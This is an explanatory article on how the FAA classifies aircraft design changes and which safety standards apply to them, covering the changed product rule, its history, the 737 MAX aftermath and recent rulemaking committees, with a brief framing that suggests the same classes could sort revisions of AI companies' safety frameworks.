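# How the FAA classifies aircraft design changes, and how the same classes could sort revisions of AI safety policies

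## Type certificates, safety standards and the classes of design change

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, approves aircraft designs by issuing type certificates. A manufacturer obtains one before selling a new airliner and can then build many aircraft to the approved design. Engines and propellers have their own type certificates. Manufacturers keep altering their designs for as long as they sell them, and other companies alter those designs too, so federal law classifies the changes in two ways. The first classification determines how the FAA approves a change, and the second determines whether the changed aircraft has to meet today's safety standards or may keep the standards its predecessor met.

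The system also interests people who study AI safety policy. Companies that develop advanced AI publish and revise safety frameworks, which state what dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards those capabilities trigger. Readers of a revised framework have to work out whether the company tidied the wording or changed its commitments, and aviation already has classes for a similar judgment.

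### What the FAA approves

The procedures are in part 21 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the government keeps current online in the eCFR. Under section 21.31, the type design consists of the drawings and specifications that define the product's configuration, the information on dimensions, materials and processes that defines its strength, and the airworthiness limitations in its maintenance instructions. It also includes any other data needed to judge, by comparison, the airworthiness of later products of the same type.

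Under section 21.41, a type certificate includes the type design, the operating limitations, a data sheet, and the regulations with which the FAA recorded compliance. Each approved design is therefore tied to specific versions of the regulations, and much of the law on changes concerns when an applicant must comply with newer ones.

That rulebook is the certification basis. According to the FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016), an advisory circular that describes one acceptable way to comply with the law on changes, the basis includes special conditions, exemptions from particular rules and findings of equivalent safety, as well as the ordinary airworthiness rules. Special conditions are safety requirements that the FAA writes for one design because the existing rules do not cover a novel feature. Findings of equivalent safety are for designs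 that do not literally comply with a rule but compensate in some other way.

Every rule in a certification basis has an amendment level, which is the dated version of the rule that applies to that design. Part 25 of Title 14 holds the standards for transport category airplanes, the class that includes airliners, and its amendments have numbers such as 25-41 and 25-123. The circular gives a sample table for a change to a part 25 airplane. The airplane's old certification basis includes section 25.1309, on equipment and systems, at amendment 25-41, but the version in force when the applicant files for the change is 25-123. The applicant proposes 25-123 for the areas that the change affects and 25-41 for the rest, so two versions of the same rule would apply to one airplane. Another section in the table, 25.1703, on electrical wiring, does not appear in the old basis.

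### How the date of application fixes the standards

Under section 21.17, an applicant with a new design must meet the standards in force on the date of application, plus any special conditions. This lets engineers work to fixed standards through years of development. Because those standards can become outdated, an application expires after five years for a transport category aircraft and after three years for any other type certificate, unless the FAA agrees at the start to a longer period.

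An applicant who exceeds the time limit can file a new application or extend the old one. With an extension, the applicant picks a new reference date for the rules, which for an airliner may not be more than five years before the certificate is issued. If a manufacturer applied in January 2020 and received its certificate in January 2027, the earliest date it could pick would be January 2022, so the airliner would have to meet the applicable amendments that took effect in the two years after the original application. An applicant may also choose to meet a later amendment, but then has to meet any other amendment that the FAA finds directly related, which stops applicants from adopting only the convenient parts of a revision.

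A type certificate lasts until the holder surrenders it, the FAA suspends or revokes it, or it reaches an end date set by the FAA. The holder, or a company it licenses, may keep building new aircraft under the certificate, and a successful airliner can stay in production for decades.

The FAA continually amends its airworthiness standards to improve safety, according to the *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Extension Charter* (2026), which extended the work of an advisory committee on the rules for design changes. New technology also leads to amendments. The FAA first handles a novel feature with a special condition, and if the same condition keeps recurring, the agency can turn it into a general rule. On June 26, 2026, the FAA published a proposal to do this for part 25. *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* reports that the agency wants to codify exemptions and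 special conditions it frequently issues, which it expects to save time and money while maintaining or improving safety. A newer amendment is therefore not always stricter, since some amendments codify what the FAA was already asking of applicants case by case.

Some new requirements apply directly to old designs. Part 26 requires certain safety improvements on transport category airplanes, including newly built examples of an older type. The FAA can also issue an airworthiness directive, an order to correct an unsafe condition, and the certificate holder must then submit design changes if the agency finds them necessary. Otherwise, an unchanged design keeps its original certification basis. The question of whether newer standards apply comes up mostly when someone proposes a change.

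### Amended and supplemental certificates

The route to approval depends partly on who makes the change. Under section 21.113, in the eCFR's *Supplemental Type Certificates*, a type certificate holder who makes a major change may apply to amend that certificate or apply for a supplemental type certificate. Anyone else must apply for a supplemental certificate, so in practice a supplemental certificate usually means that a company other than the holder has changed the design.

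According to the FAA's *Supplemental Type Certificates*, a supplemental certificate consists of the FAA's approval of a change and the type certificate already issued for the product. The approval also covers how the change affects the original design. One aircraft can have several supplemental certificates. In an example from the FAA's slide presentation *Application of § 21.101 Designation of Applicable Regulations*, one company fits a helicopter with a four-screen cockpit display, a second adds navigation and communication radios, and a third installs an autopilot. None of the three built the helicopter, and each holds a separate supplemental certificate for its change.

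The choice of route does not change the standards. An applicant for a supplemental certificate must satisfy section 21.101, the main rule for deciding which standards a change must meet, just as the original manufacturer would. The 2016 circular states that the FAA's determination does not depend on which of them originates the change.

### Who does the work

The applicant does most of the work. It must run the inspections and tests, show compliance with every applicable requirement, tell the FAA how it showed compliance, and sign a statement certifying that it has complied. For most new aircraft, the flight tests include at least 150 hours of operation, or 300 if the aircraft has turbine engines of a type new to certified aircraft. The FAA examines the type design, makes any inspection or test it needs, and then decides whether the product meets the standards (or compensates for any it doesn't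 meet) and whether any feature makes it unsafe. If the findings are favorable, the agency has little room to refuse, because under the statute, which OpenJurist reproduces, the Administrator "shall issue" the certificate. The choice of standards for the certification basis therefore matters a great deal. For a changed design, the applicant proposes both the class of the change and the certification basis, and the FAA decides whether to accept them.

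A manufacturer's own employees can do part of the FAA's work. Under an Organization Designation Authorization, a company sets up a unit of two or more people who perform listed functions on the agency's behalf. Aircraft manufacturers may receive authority to approve design changes in their own products, according to the FAA's *Delegated Organizations*. The company pays the unit's members, but they answer to the FAA for this work, according to *Organization Designation Authorization*, by the law firm Adams and Reese. The FAA still issues original type certificates itself, after reviewing the unit's work.

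The arrangement creates an obvious conflict of interest, which the rules in the eCFR's *Organization Designation Authorization* are meant to limit. The FAA must approve the unit's procedures manual. The company must protect the unit's members from conflicting duties and other interference. The members may not issue an approval until the FAA has made any findings it reserves for itself. The FAA may inspect the company's records and facilities at any time, and may suspend or end the authorization for any reason.

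The FAA has changed how much of the classification of design changes it delegates. An older order let applicants decide that a change was not significant, which allows a design to keep older standards. According to the FAA's slides, a July 2017 revision removed that passage and left the details of any such delegation to the agency's general orders on delegated authority. The latest order for delegated organizations is the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2025). The FAA plans to rely more on such organizations because it finds them easier to manage than many individual designees, according to *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025) by the trade association NATA.

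### Two questions about every change

The law first asks how a change gets its approval. Section 21.93, in the eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, divides changes into minor and major. A minor change is one with no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that bears on airworthiness, and every other change is major. For a minor change, the applicant may use a method acceptable to the FAA and obtain approval before sending the agency any supporting data. For a major change the applicant must supply the data, show that the change and the areas it affects comply with the applicable requirements, and certify as much. (The same section has extra labels for changes that may affect noise, emissions or fuel efficiency. These lead to separate environmental rules and apply on top of the minor or major class.)

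Sections 21.101 and 21.19, together known as the changed product rule, determine which standards a design change must meet. By default, the change must meet the standards in force on the date of the application for it. The applicant can go back to older standards only as far as the rule's exceptions allow.

A change that the FAA finds not significant may meet older standards, though none older than those already in the certification basis. A significant change is, in brief, one that alters the product's general configuration, its principles of construction or the assumptions behind its certification. It must meet current standards, and so must the areas it affects, unless the applicant can justify an exception. A substantial change is so extensive that it requires an almost complete new investigation of compliance. It also requires a new type certificate, and the whole product, including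 unaltered parts, must then meet current standards.

The FAA treats every minor change as not significant, so it sorts only major changes into significant and not significant.

| Class of change | How it gets approval | Which standards apply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor (automatically not significant) | By a method acceptable to the FAA; data may follow later | Those in the existing certification basis |
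| Major, not significant | Data and a showing of compliance, for an amended or supplemental certificate | Older standards, back to the existing certification basis, if adequate for the change |
| Major, significant | The same | Current standards for the change and the areas it affects, apart from justified exceptions |
| Major, substantial | Application for a new type certificate | Current standards for the entire product |

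The practice of testing whether a change is substantial only after classing it as major rests partly on the circular, which is not binding law. Section 21.19 applies to anyone who proposes to change a product and does not mention major changes. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee wants the rule to make this order clear, and its *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) confirms that aim.

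The requirements are easier for aircraft of 6,000 pounds or less, other than rotorcraft, and for some other small types. A change to one of these aircraft is first judged against its existing certification basis, but the FAA may apply newer standards if it finds the change significant in a particular area.

A change that the FAA finds not significant may still have to meet later standards. The circular's example is a flight-critical electronic display of air data, added to a part 25 airplane whose certification basis has no requirements for protection against lightning and high-intensity radio fields. The FAA applies the later rules on both hazards to that change. An applicant can also skip the question of significance by accepting current standards for the change and the areas it affects. This avoids a dispute with the FAA, but it sets a new regulatory basis for later related changes in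 the same area.

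## Minor or major: the test of appreciable effect

Section 21.93(a), in the eCFR, defines a minor change as one that has no appreciable effect on the product's weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics, or any other characteristic that affects airworthiness. The section does not explain these terms, but "operational characteristics" roughly covers how the aircraft flies and what the crew must do to fly it. The final catch-all would cover new seat covers that weigh the same as the old ones but burn faster, because they would make a cabin fire worse while leaving the five named characteristics much as they were.

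Every change that is not minor is major, so one appreciable effect is enough to make a change major. An applicant who cannot rule out such an effect cannot safely call the change minor, so doubtful cases go in the stricter class. The effect can be good or bad. If a manufacturer redesigns a wing spar to improve safety and the wing becomes much stronger, the change is still major.

### How the FAA approves each class

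Section 21.95 lets an applicant get a minor change approved before sending the FAA any data. The FAA's 2023 draft policy statement, *Classification of Type Design Changes That Would Materially Alter Safety Critical Information*, describes the section as allowing certain applicants to approve minor changes themselves. The changes must still meet the airworthiness standards. A footnote in the draft states that the duty to show compliance under section 21.101(a) extends to minor changes.

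Under section 21.97, an applicant for approval of a major change must provide data, which become part of the type design, show compliance, and submit a certifying statement. For an aircraft engine, the approval covers only the configuration that the applicant changed, unless the applicant identifies other configurations of the same engine type in the data and shows that the change is compatible with each.

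The main practical difference between minor and major changes is when the FAA sees the supporting data. If a company wrongly classes a change as minor, the agency may not see the data until the company has already approved the change.

### Noise, emissions and fuel efficiency

Some changes get an extra label because they may worsen noise, emissions or fuel efficiency. A voluntary change that may increase an aircraft's noise is an acoustical change, subject to part 36 of the regulations. One that may increase fuel venting or exhaust emissions from an airplane or engine is an emissions change, subject to part 34. In 2024 the FAA added the fuel efficiency change, which may increase either an airplane's fuel efficiency metric value or its maximum takeoff mass and is subject to part 38.

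These tests are narrower than the airworthiness test because each concerns one or two named quantities and only an increase counts. They are also easier to trigger because they omit the word "appreciable" and a possible increase is enough. A new external antenna on a jet might be a minor change and still count as both an acoustical change and a fuel efficiency change, if its drag could raise fuel burn and the airflow around it could add noise.

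The FAA excludes many design changes from the acoustical category. On jets, it excludes changes limited to flying with the landing gear down for the whole flight or to carrying a spare engine outside the aircraft. It also excludes some temporary engine changes that allow no more than 90 days of operation. No change to a helicopter used only for agriculture, firefighting or carrying external loads counts as acoustical. For other helicopters, adding floats or skis does not count.

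### The dispute over "appreciable"

The regulation does not define "appreciable". According to *21.93*, a 2009 post by the Modification and Replacement Parts Association (MARPA), an earlier FAA advisory committee had admitted that the wording gives the public no objective standard. That year, the FAA drafted an advisory circular with a method to help applicants for supplemental type certificates (STCs) classify their changes, according to AIN's *FAA Seeks Analysis of Major/Minor STC Changes* (2009).

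Under the FAA's draft *Determining the Classification of a Change to Type Design*, an applicant first described the affected system before and after the change, including what it did, how it interacted with other systems and how it was physically installed. The applicant then listed every difference, however subtle, and looked for hazards that the differences could cause, separately or in combination. Next, the applicant traced each hazard through a chain of causes to a failure at the level of the whole product, and rated that failure on a five-level scale.

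| Severity level | Effect of the failure | Class of the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Little or no effect on continued safe flight | Minor |
| 2 | Safe flight and landing still possible, but the aircraft or crew may be less able to cope with bad conditions or further failures | Minor |
| 3 | Safe flight and landing still possible, but the aircraft or crew will be less able to cope | Minor or major, after review by the FAA |
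| 4 | May prevent continued safe flight and landing | Major |
| 5 | Will prevent continued safe operation | Major |

A single failure at level 4 or 5 was enough to make the change major, and the applicant could stop the assessment there. The FAA gave the example of a new type of wire. In the fuel system, a fault in the wire could ignite or rupture a tank, so the severity would presumably be high. In the cabin entertainment system, the same wire would presumably rate low if it did not run near anything critical.

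Three trade associations objected, mainly because they thought the FAA was measuring the wrong thing. The Aviation Suppliers Association's *ASA Comments on Draft AC 21.93* (2009) used the example of a replacement part identical to the original, which companies other than the aircraft's manufacturer can make under a parts manufacturer approval from the FAA. An identical part cannot have an appreciable effect on airworthiness, but it would rate level 5 if its failure, like the original's, would bring the aircraft down. The Aeronautical Repair Station Association (ARSA, 2009) made the same point about a slightly thicker fuel-system wire with the same insulation, which it expected to be classified as major automatically.

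The FAA could have answered that an applicant who swaps in an identical part has no differences to assess, and so never has to use the severity scale. I don't think that answer is enough to save the method.

 

An applicant that found any real difference in a critical system had to rate its severity by how critical the system was, however small the difference. The scale also left out probability, which the FAA considers together with severity elsewhere. For example, under section 25.1309, a failure that could destroy an airliner must be expected less than once in a billion flight hours, as the agency explains in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024).

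Part of the disagreement was about grammar. The list in section 21.93(a) ends with the words "affecting the airworthiness of the product", from which the FAA concluded that a change's final effect on airworthiness decides its class. ARSA thought the words described weight, balance and the other listed characteristics as ones that affect airworthiness, so an applicant should assess the change's effect on each of them. A large increase in weight is automatically major under ARSA's reading, while the applicant could still argue under the FAA's that the extra weight does no harm. But the FAA's reading also makes it harder to classify a tiny change to a critical system as minor.

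An appendix to the FAA's draft, quoted by the Aviation Suppliers Association, called an effect appreciable when the change would invalidate earlier compliance with certain airworthiness standards. MARPA's complaint that the FAA had not defined "appreciable" was therefore not quite right. The suppliers dismissed the definition as circular, because whether a change needs a new approval depends on its class. But the definition had more content than they acknowledged, because an engineer can check whether an old test or calculation still holds without knowing the class of the change.

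The suppliers preferred the conclusion of an advisory committee that had studied the phrase in 2001. The committee distinguished an appreciable effect from "no effect" and "some effect", took "appreciable" to mean "significant", and recommended using "significant" in the regulations instead. The new wording would confirm that a change with a small effect can be minor, but it would not specify the threshold. It would also invite confusion with section 21.101, where a significant change is a major change that passes a further test.

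The associations also objected to the paperwork. According to the Aviation Suppliers Association, the regulation does not require a written analysis to support a minor classification, and a company that classifies a change correctly without one breaks no rule. If the FAA disputes a classification in an enforcement case, it has to prove the classification wrong. The association cited National Transportation Safety Board decisions from 1987 and 2002 in which the FAA failed to do so. The definition may push doubtful changes into the major class, but in those cases the doubt helped the person who had treated the work as minor.

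On April 1, 2010, the FAA told commenters by email that it would rewrite the circular and publish a new draft in the third quarter, according to AviationPros' *FAA Withdraws Major Design Change Guidance for Overhaul* (2010). The regulation still uses the word "appreciable" without defining it.

A later FAA policy, *Approval of Non-Required Safety Enhancing Equipment (NORSEE)* (2016), treats the size of a change and the severity of a failure separately. It covers optional equipment meant to make aircraft safer. One of its approval routes requires both that the equipment be a minor change to the type design and that its failure have only minor effects. The FAA would not have needed both conditions if the severity of a failure determined the class of a change.

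### The European version

The European Union's counterpart, point 21.A.91 of its own Part 21, also classifies a change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on any of the characteristics it lists, and as major otherwise. The European list includes certified noise and emissions levels, which US law handles through separate labels. An appreciable increase in certified noise therefore makes a change major in Europe, while in the United States the same change would be acoustical and could still be minor.

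Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) on what counts as appreciable classifies a change as major if it introduces or affects a function whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. This resembles the FAA's 2009 approach, but EASA also has other conditions. Some concern the work of showing compliance, such as using a method that EASA has not previously accepted for that kind of change.

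### Who classifies a change

In the United States, the holder of a type certificate classifies its proposed changes, according to the FAA's 2023 draft policy. The 2024 notice in the Federal Register reports that every US company with a type certificate for a part 25 airplane, except Lockheed Martin, also has a delegated unit that acts for the FAA. Some of these units can carry out certification projects without notifying the FAA beforehand, so the procedures manual, which the FAA approves, is one of the agency's main controls over how the company classifies changes.

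The FAA has tightened its supervision of the people who act on its behalf. The FAA's *Past News Updates* lists two policy memos from October 2021. One concerns FAA approval of the staff that certificate holders select for their delegated units. The other assigns FAA advisors to the engineering and flight test members of the units at Boeing, General Electric and Pratt & Whitney. In 2019, the agency also offered its outside engineering designees training on telling major changes from minor ones.

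After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Congress passed a law that led the FAA to narrow what counts as a minor change. The 2020 law directed the FAA to require airliner manufacturers to disclose safety critical information, including details of the autopilot, the autothrottle, and any system that can move the flight controls without a command from the crew, as well as any failure likely to be hazardous or catastrophic. In its draft policy, the FAA reasoned that such information concerns airworthiness by definition, so a change that would materially alter it cannot be minor. The draft gave FAA staff and delegated organizations six months to update their manuals. The agency finalized the policy in late 2023, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Makes Progress On Required Certification Changes*.

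The FAA's *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information*, a notice from March 2025, defines "materially alter" for disclosure purposes as potentially affecting or negating a showing of compliance, an assumption used in certification, or the FAA's level of involvement. Without a definition, the phrase could have caused the same trouble as "appreciable". The part about a showing of compliance is close to the definition of "appreciable" that the suppliers rejected in 2009, though "potentially affecting" sets a lower threshold than "invalidate".

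The draft policy also avoids the problem of the identical part. It considers how severe a failure could be, but severity makes a change major only if the change alters the safety information, which an exact copy does not. But the draft applies only to certificate holders who amend their own type certificates for transport category airplanes, not to other companies that apply for supplemental certificates.

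### Three changes put through the test

One example that MARPA considers obviously minor is a replacement part that a company makes under license from the original manufacturer. The part has the same weight, strength and reliability as the one it replaces, and the crew would notice no difference. The change is minor even if the part belongs to a critical system.

Suppose an airline upgrades its cabin entertainment system, and the installer reroutes one of the wires and runs a higher current through it. If the new route passes close to the fuel system's wiring, a fault in the entertainment wire could endanger the fuel system, even though the added weight is negligible and passengers can do without films. The FAA's 2009 draft used a similar example to show why applicants should consider differences together, since the higher current and the new route might each be harmless alone. The change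 is major unless the installer can show that the wiring has no appreciable effect on the fuel system's safety.

The last example is a change to software alone. The 737 MAX had flight control software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer without pilot input. During development, Boeing raised the limit on that movement from 0.55 to 2.5 degrees, as the Federal Register notice recounts, and extended the software's use from high altitude to relatively low altitudes and speeds. Boeing made these changes while the FAA was already reviewing the airplane as a change to the 737's type certificate, so the revision was part of a larger project.

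The same revision to an airplane already in service would not change its weight or balance, but it would let the software move the stabilizer about four and a half times as far, and in more phases of flight. That is an appreciable effect on operational characteristics, so the change would be major. It would also be major under the 2023 policy, because it alters information about a system that acts on the flight controls automatically. In the actual case, investigators found that Boeing had not adequately disclosed the increase to the FAA, and that its safety assessments had considered a single activation of MCAS but not repeated ones.

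## From keeping old standards by default to meeting current ones

Classifying a change as major determines how the FAA approves it, but not which version of the safety standards the change must meet. For decades, applicants could usually choose the version their aircraft already met. In 2000 the FAA made the current standards the default, and several ideas it rejected then have come up again in a review that Congress ordered in 2020.

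### The rule before 2000

Before the early 1940s, a manufacturer that wanted to fit a different engine had to apply for a new type certificate and meet the standards then in force. According to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (1997), the proposal that led to the present rule, this was not a great burden because the standards changed little from year to year. When technology and standards began to change faster, fitting a new engine could mean meeting many unfamiliar requirements, which might discourage manufacturers from making safety improvements. The FAA's predecessor therefore began to require a new certificate only for extensive changes.

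Other changes came under section 21.101. Its earlier version let the applicant choose between the rules recorded in the type certificate and the rules in force on the date of application. An applicant who chose the newer rules also had to meet any directly related amendments, as applicants still do. The section did not authorize the FAA to require newer rules simply because they were safer.

The FAA could require a manufacturer to meet later rules if the old ones did not provide adequate standards for the change, usually because nobody had foreseen the new feature when the old rules were written. Even then, the agency aimed only to match the level of safety that the old rules had set. In 1980, for example, a manufacturer put turboprops in place of the piston engines on a small airplane certified in 1964. The FAA had adapted its small-airplane rules to turboprops in 1969, so the manufacturer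 complied with those rules and the agency wrote no special conditions for the engines.

The FAA tried to shift the starting point through internal policy before it changed the law. In a 1990 order, it told staff to begin with current rules when a derivative aircraft, engine or propeller involved a significant change. Companies that modify aircraft already in service later objected that the order was unenforceable and that the FAA had never applied it to supplemental type certificates.

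### The case for a new default

Regulators and industry groups from North America and Europe began work on a new rule in 1989. Their group later became part of the FAA's standing Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee (1994), which sent the agency a draft in October 1994. The FAA published its proposal on May 2, 1997.

Its main reason was that manufacturers were producing fewer new designs and repeatedly changing old ones. Each new model might differ little from the one before, but the differences added up. The FAA described a jet airliner that was about 40 percent longer than the original model and 92 percent heavier at maximum takeoff, though no single change had been extensive enough to require a new certificate. In another case, a twin-engine piston airplane had acquired turboprops, a longer and taller fuselage, a modified wing, different landing gear and 42 percent more takeoff weight.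 Companies other than the certificate holder made most of those changes, which is partly why the FAA wanted the same rule for supplemental certificates.

The FAA wrote that in practice these aircraft had features addressing the intent of most current standards, even though nobody had to prove it. Its proposal therefore rested on a gap in what the law required. The FAA did not claim that the aircraft were unsafe, and it offered no accident record to show that changed designs were more dangerous than new ones.

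Some manufacturers and foreign authorities also complained that changed products had an unfair competitive advantage over new designs, which had to meet later standards. Fairchild Aircraft suspected that this was the real motive for the new rule. In the final rule, published in the Federal Register (2000), the FAA acknowledged that the complaint had helped trigger the work but said that the rule's justification was safety.

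The agency did not go as far as requiring the whole aircraft to meet current standards. It argued that redesigning parts that worked well would be expensive and could introduce new problems. In the 1980s, it had let three applicants convert Boeing 727s from three engines to two without a new type certificate, provided that every area affected by the conversion met current standards. As a compromise, the 1997 proposal made that condition the general rule.

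### What the 2000 rule changed

The final rule of June 7, 2000 made current standards the default and required applicants to show that an exception applies before using older ones. Previously, the FAA had to show that the older standards were inadequate. The agency expected the change to reduce its administrative work because applicants would prepare the analysis. The rule set a starting date of December 10, 2001 for airliners and one year later for most other products.

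The FAA wrote at the time that section 21.101 covered only major changes, although its later guidance brings in minor ones too.

The Federal Register notice summarizes more than 90 comments on the proposal. More than half concerned small aircraft and supplemental certificates. Companies that modify small aircraft complained that large-aircraft manufacturers had designed the rule, and that many modifiers had learned of it only late in the comment period. The FAA replied that their trade associations were present when the advisory committee unanimously approved the draft in 1994.

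The easier procedure for small aircraft, which also covers helicopters of 3,000 pounds or less without turbine engines, was a concession. It moved only the initial analysis from the applicant to the FAA. If the FAA found that a later rule should apply, the applicant still had to comply or argue for an exception.

The Experimental Aircraft Association, which represents amateur builders and owners, predicted that higher certification costs would discourage improvements to older aircraft. The FAA disagreed, but gave no evidence on how owners or modifiers would respond. Its answer is hard to reconcile with its own proposal, where it said that standards were relaxed in the 1940s for fear that strict ones would deter useful changes, and gave the same reason for exempting unaffected areas. The exceptions presumably reduce the deterrent, but they don't remove it, because preparing the case for an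 exception also costs money.

Britain's Civil Aviation Authority objected that the rule was too weak because unaffected areas could keep outdated standards indefinitely. It wanted the FAA to judge accumulated changes against the design first certified. Another commenter proposed a safety review every ten years for airplanes that stayed in production under the exception for unaffected areas. The FAA rejected the review because the exception depended on whether a change affected an area, and the passage of time does not alter that. This reasoning answers the commenter within the rule's own logic, but it does not address the British objection that old standards should eventually expire. The FAA also considered requiring complete recertification every ten years but dismissed it as impracticable.

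### What the FAA expected it to cost

To estimate the new rule's effects, the FAA drew a random sample of 250 projects from its records of 13,448 applications to change a design. Experienced certification staff had enough information to judge how 227 of the projects would have fared under the rule.

| Expected result under the new rule | Share of projects |
| --- | --- |
| Older standards allowed because the change is not significant | 49.3% |
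| Older standards allowed because newer ones would add little safety or be impractical | 9.7% |
| Later standards apply, raising costs by less than 10% | 36.1% |
| Later standards apply, raising costs by 10% to 25% | 3.5% |
| Later standards apply, raising costs by more than 25% | 1.3% |

Even with current standards as the default, the FAA expected about 59 percent of projects to keep older standards. It estimated that the extra paperwork would take 17,218 hours a year and cost $53.1 million over 20 years, and that meeting later standards would cost $128.0 million over the same period.

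The second figure is weak because the FAA had no reliable data on the size of projects and assumed that each one cost $100,000. The estimate is proportional to that number. The FAA's example of a $100,000 project was a medical system for a helicopter, and its other examples were cheaper. A derivative airliner costs far more, so the total is a poor guide to the projects that had prompted the rule. The first-year figure of $4.8 million also holds only if the costliest group averages an increase of no more than about 40 percent, although that group has no upper limit.

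The FAA did not quantify the benefits. It argued that they would justify the rule's costs in every case, because an applicant need not meet a later standard if the cost is out of proportion to the gain in safety. The Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade group, objected that the government should not adopt a rule without quantifying its costs and benefits. The FAA's argument has some force for redesign costs, if the agency and the applicant judge the exceptions well. It does not cover the $53.1 million in paperwork, much of which applicants would spend finding out whether an exception applied.

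The sample suggested that 48 percent of small firms' applications would have to meet later standards, compared with 29 percent for large firms. The average small-firm project would cost $3,862 more, again assuming a $100,000 project. The FAA replied to 12 comments on these estimates in *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2001). One commenter expected more than $15,000 per supplemental certificate, but the FAA kept its figure because the commenter had supplied no data. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) complained in its *Regulatory Brief* that the FAA itself had presented no specific safety data or study to support the rule or its extension to small aircraft.

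### The 2012 amendment

The 2000 rule required applicants to show that the "changed product" met the applicable standards. But part 21 defines a product as an aircraft, an engine or a propeller, so read literally, the rule required applicants to show that the whole aircraft complied, including parts the change did not touch. In the Federal Register (2012), the FAA wrote that it had required this "inadvertently". It replaced "changed product" with "change and areas affected by the change", and made the same correction to section 21.97 on the approval of major changes. The amendment took effect on February 4, 2013.

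The FAA called this a clarification and published it as a final rule without first proposing it, though it invited comments and received two. Boeing worried about the administrative work of establishing a certification basis for significant changes, and the FAA said that Boeing's suggestions needed further study. Transport Canada, the Canadian regulator, feared that applicants could now judge a change at the level of a component instead of the whole aircraft, or judge several changes separately and avoid considering their combined effect.

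The FAA replied in *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) that Transport Canada had confused two issues. The amendment limited what an applicant has to prove but did not alter the test for whether a change is significant. That test still covers the whole product and takes earlier design changes into account.

The amendment narrowed the legal duty to show compliance. The FAA conceded that it removed a literal requirement to do so for unaffected areas. Under the older rule, the 1997 proposal described applicants as responsible for showing that the entire altered product complied. But they could rely on existing evidence wherever the change had not invalidated it, so engineers did not have to retest the whole aircraft. According to the FAA, the engineers' work was the same before and after 2012.

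The difference could still matter if an earlier finding of compliance was wrong. Under the old wording, the FAA could arguably have asked about the error while reviewing a change elsewhere on the aircraft. It would now have to use another power, such as an airworthiness directive if the error made the aircraft unsafe.

Transport Canada's concern about the wording has persisted. In 2022 an international group of regulators recommended adding the words "at the product level" to the test for significance. This would make the FAA's assurance part of the regulation.

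### The review that Congress ordered

Congress had been trying to streamline certification before the two 737 MAX crashes. It then shifted its focus to safety and oversight, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021). This led to the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020.

According to the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Recommendations* (2022), Section 117 of the act, which concerns changed products, required the agency to form an international team, reassess the assumptions behind amended type certificates, and improve its policy, including how it evaluates a change as part of an integrated aircraft. The FAA also had to consider whether type certificates should close to amendment after a fixed time, and whether some features, such as a new or revised flight control system,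 should rule out an amended certificate.

That team, the International Authorities Working Group, brought together regulators from the United States, the European Union, Canada, Brazil, China and Japan. They agreed on a charter in June 2021 and met weekly starting that September. An international body made sense because manufacturers sell the same aircraft in all these markets, and each regulator may have to accept designs that another has approved.

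The FAA separately asked the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit research organization, to study two reforms named in section 136 of the act. One was the time limit on amending certificates. The other would have required the FAA to issue a formal exemption, or a finding of equivalent safety, whenever a changed design did not meet the latest version of a rule. MITRE weighed the costs and benefits and recommended neither. It suggested identifying the standards most critical to safety and adjusting how far applicants could negotiate over each.

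The working group reached similar conclusions in September 2022. It recommended that authorities examine each new or amended standard and decide whether to set a date after which changed designs must meet it. This recommendation partly answers the British objection from 2000, because old standards would expire one at a time, where the danger justified it, and manufacturers could keep amending their certificates.

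The group brought back another British idea, a reference type design, which would normally be the first certified configuration. It also wanted each authority to set up an advisory board to make its decisions more consistent. In its comments on the 1997 proposal, Raytheon had similarly suggested annual reviews of the FAA's certification offices so that no region or manufacturer gained an advantage.

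Most of the regulators supported removing the exception for standards that are impractical to meet, but a few worried that their legal systems would limit their ability to grant exemptions instead. The group recommended seeking public comment on that question. It divided its other proposals into those that needed only new guidance or training and those that required new regulations or major policy changes.

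### The industry committee and the timetable

On April 15, 2024, the FAA chartered the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee to work out the details. The charter calls for a balance of viewpoints but also requires members to have experience with the rule. Most people with that experience work for companies that apply for approvals. FAA staff and foreign regulators attended as observers and technical advisers. The meetings were closed to the public.

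The committee delivered 14 recommendations on December 20, 2024, covering the classification of changes, the areas they affect and the records on type certificates. The chairs write in the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024) that the industry participants primarily developed these recommendations. The report is therefore good evidence of what manufacturers and modifiers consider workable, but weaker evidence of how strict the rule should be, since those companies would pay for stricter standards.

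The international regulators provided some check on this. In August 2025 they told the committee that one of its proposed definitions was imprecise and would probably alter how many changes were classed as significant, perhaps lowering the number. The committee agreed to simplify the definition.

The committee had reconvened in February 2025, and that July the FAA asked it to define key terms and say more about affected areas, exceptions and the documentation of certification bases. In March 2026 the FAA extended the charter to July 15, 2026. The committee finished on July 8 with an *Addendum to Final Report* (2026), which lists 27 further recommendations. Under one of them, the FAA would no longer count later amendments to the standards when deciding whether a change is significant, reversing a choice it made in 2000.

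The committee only advises, so the FAA has to decide which recommendations to adopt. It can put some into effect by revising the 2016 circular, but others would change the wording of sections 21.19 and 21.101 and so need rulemaking. The 2026 charter set a deadline for the committee's work but none for a proposed or final rule.

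## When a change is significant

If a major change does not need a new type certificate, the applicant must next determine whether it is significant, because current standards apply to significant changes by default. The FAA's 2016 circular describes the process in eight steps, of which the first five classify the change and the last three determine which standards it must meet.

### Describing a change and grouping its parts

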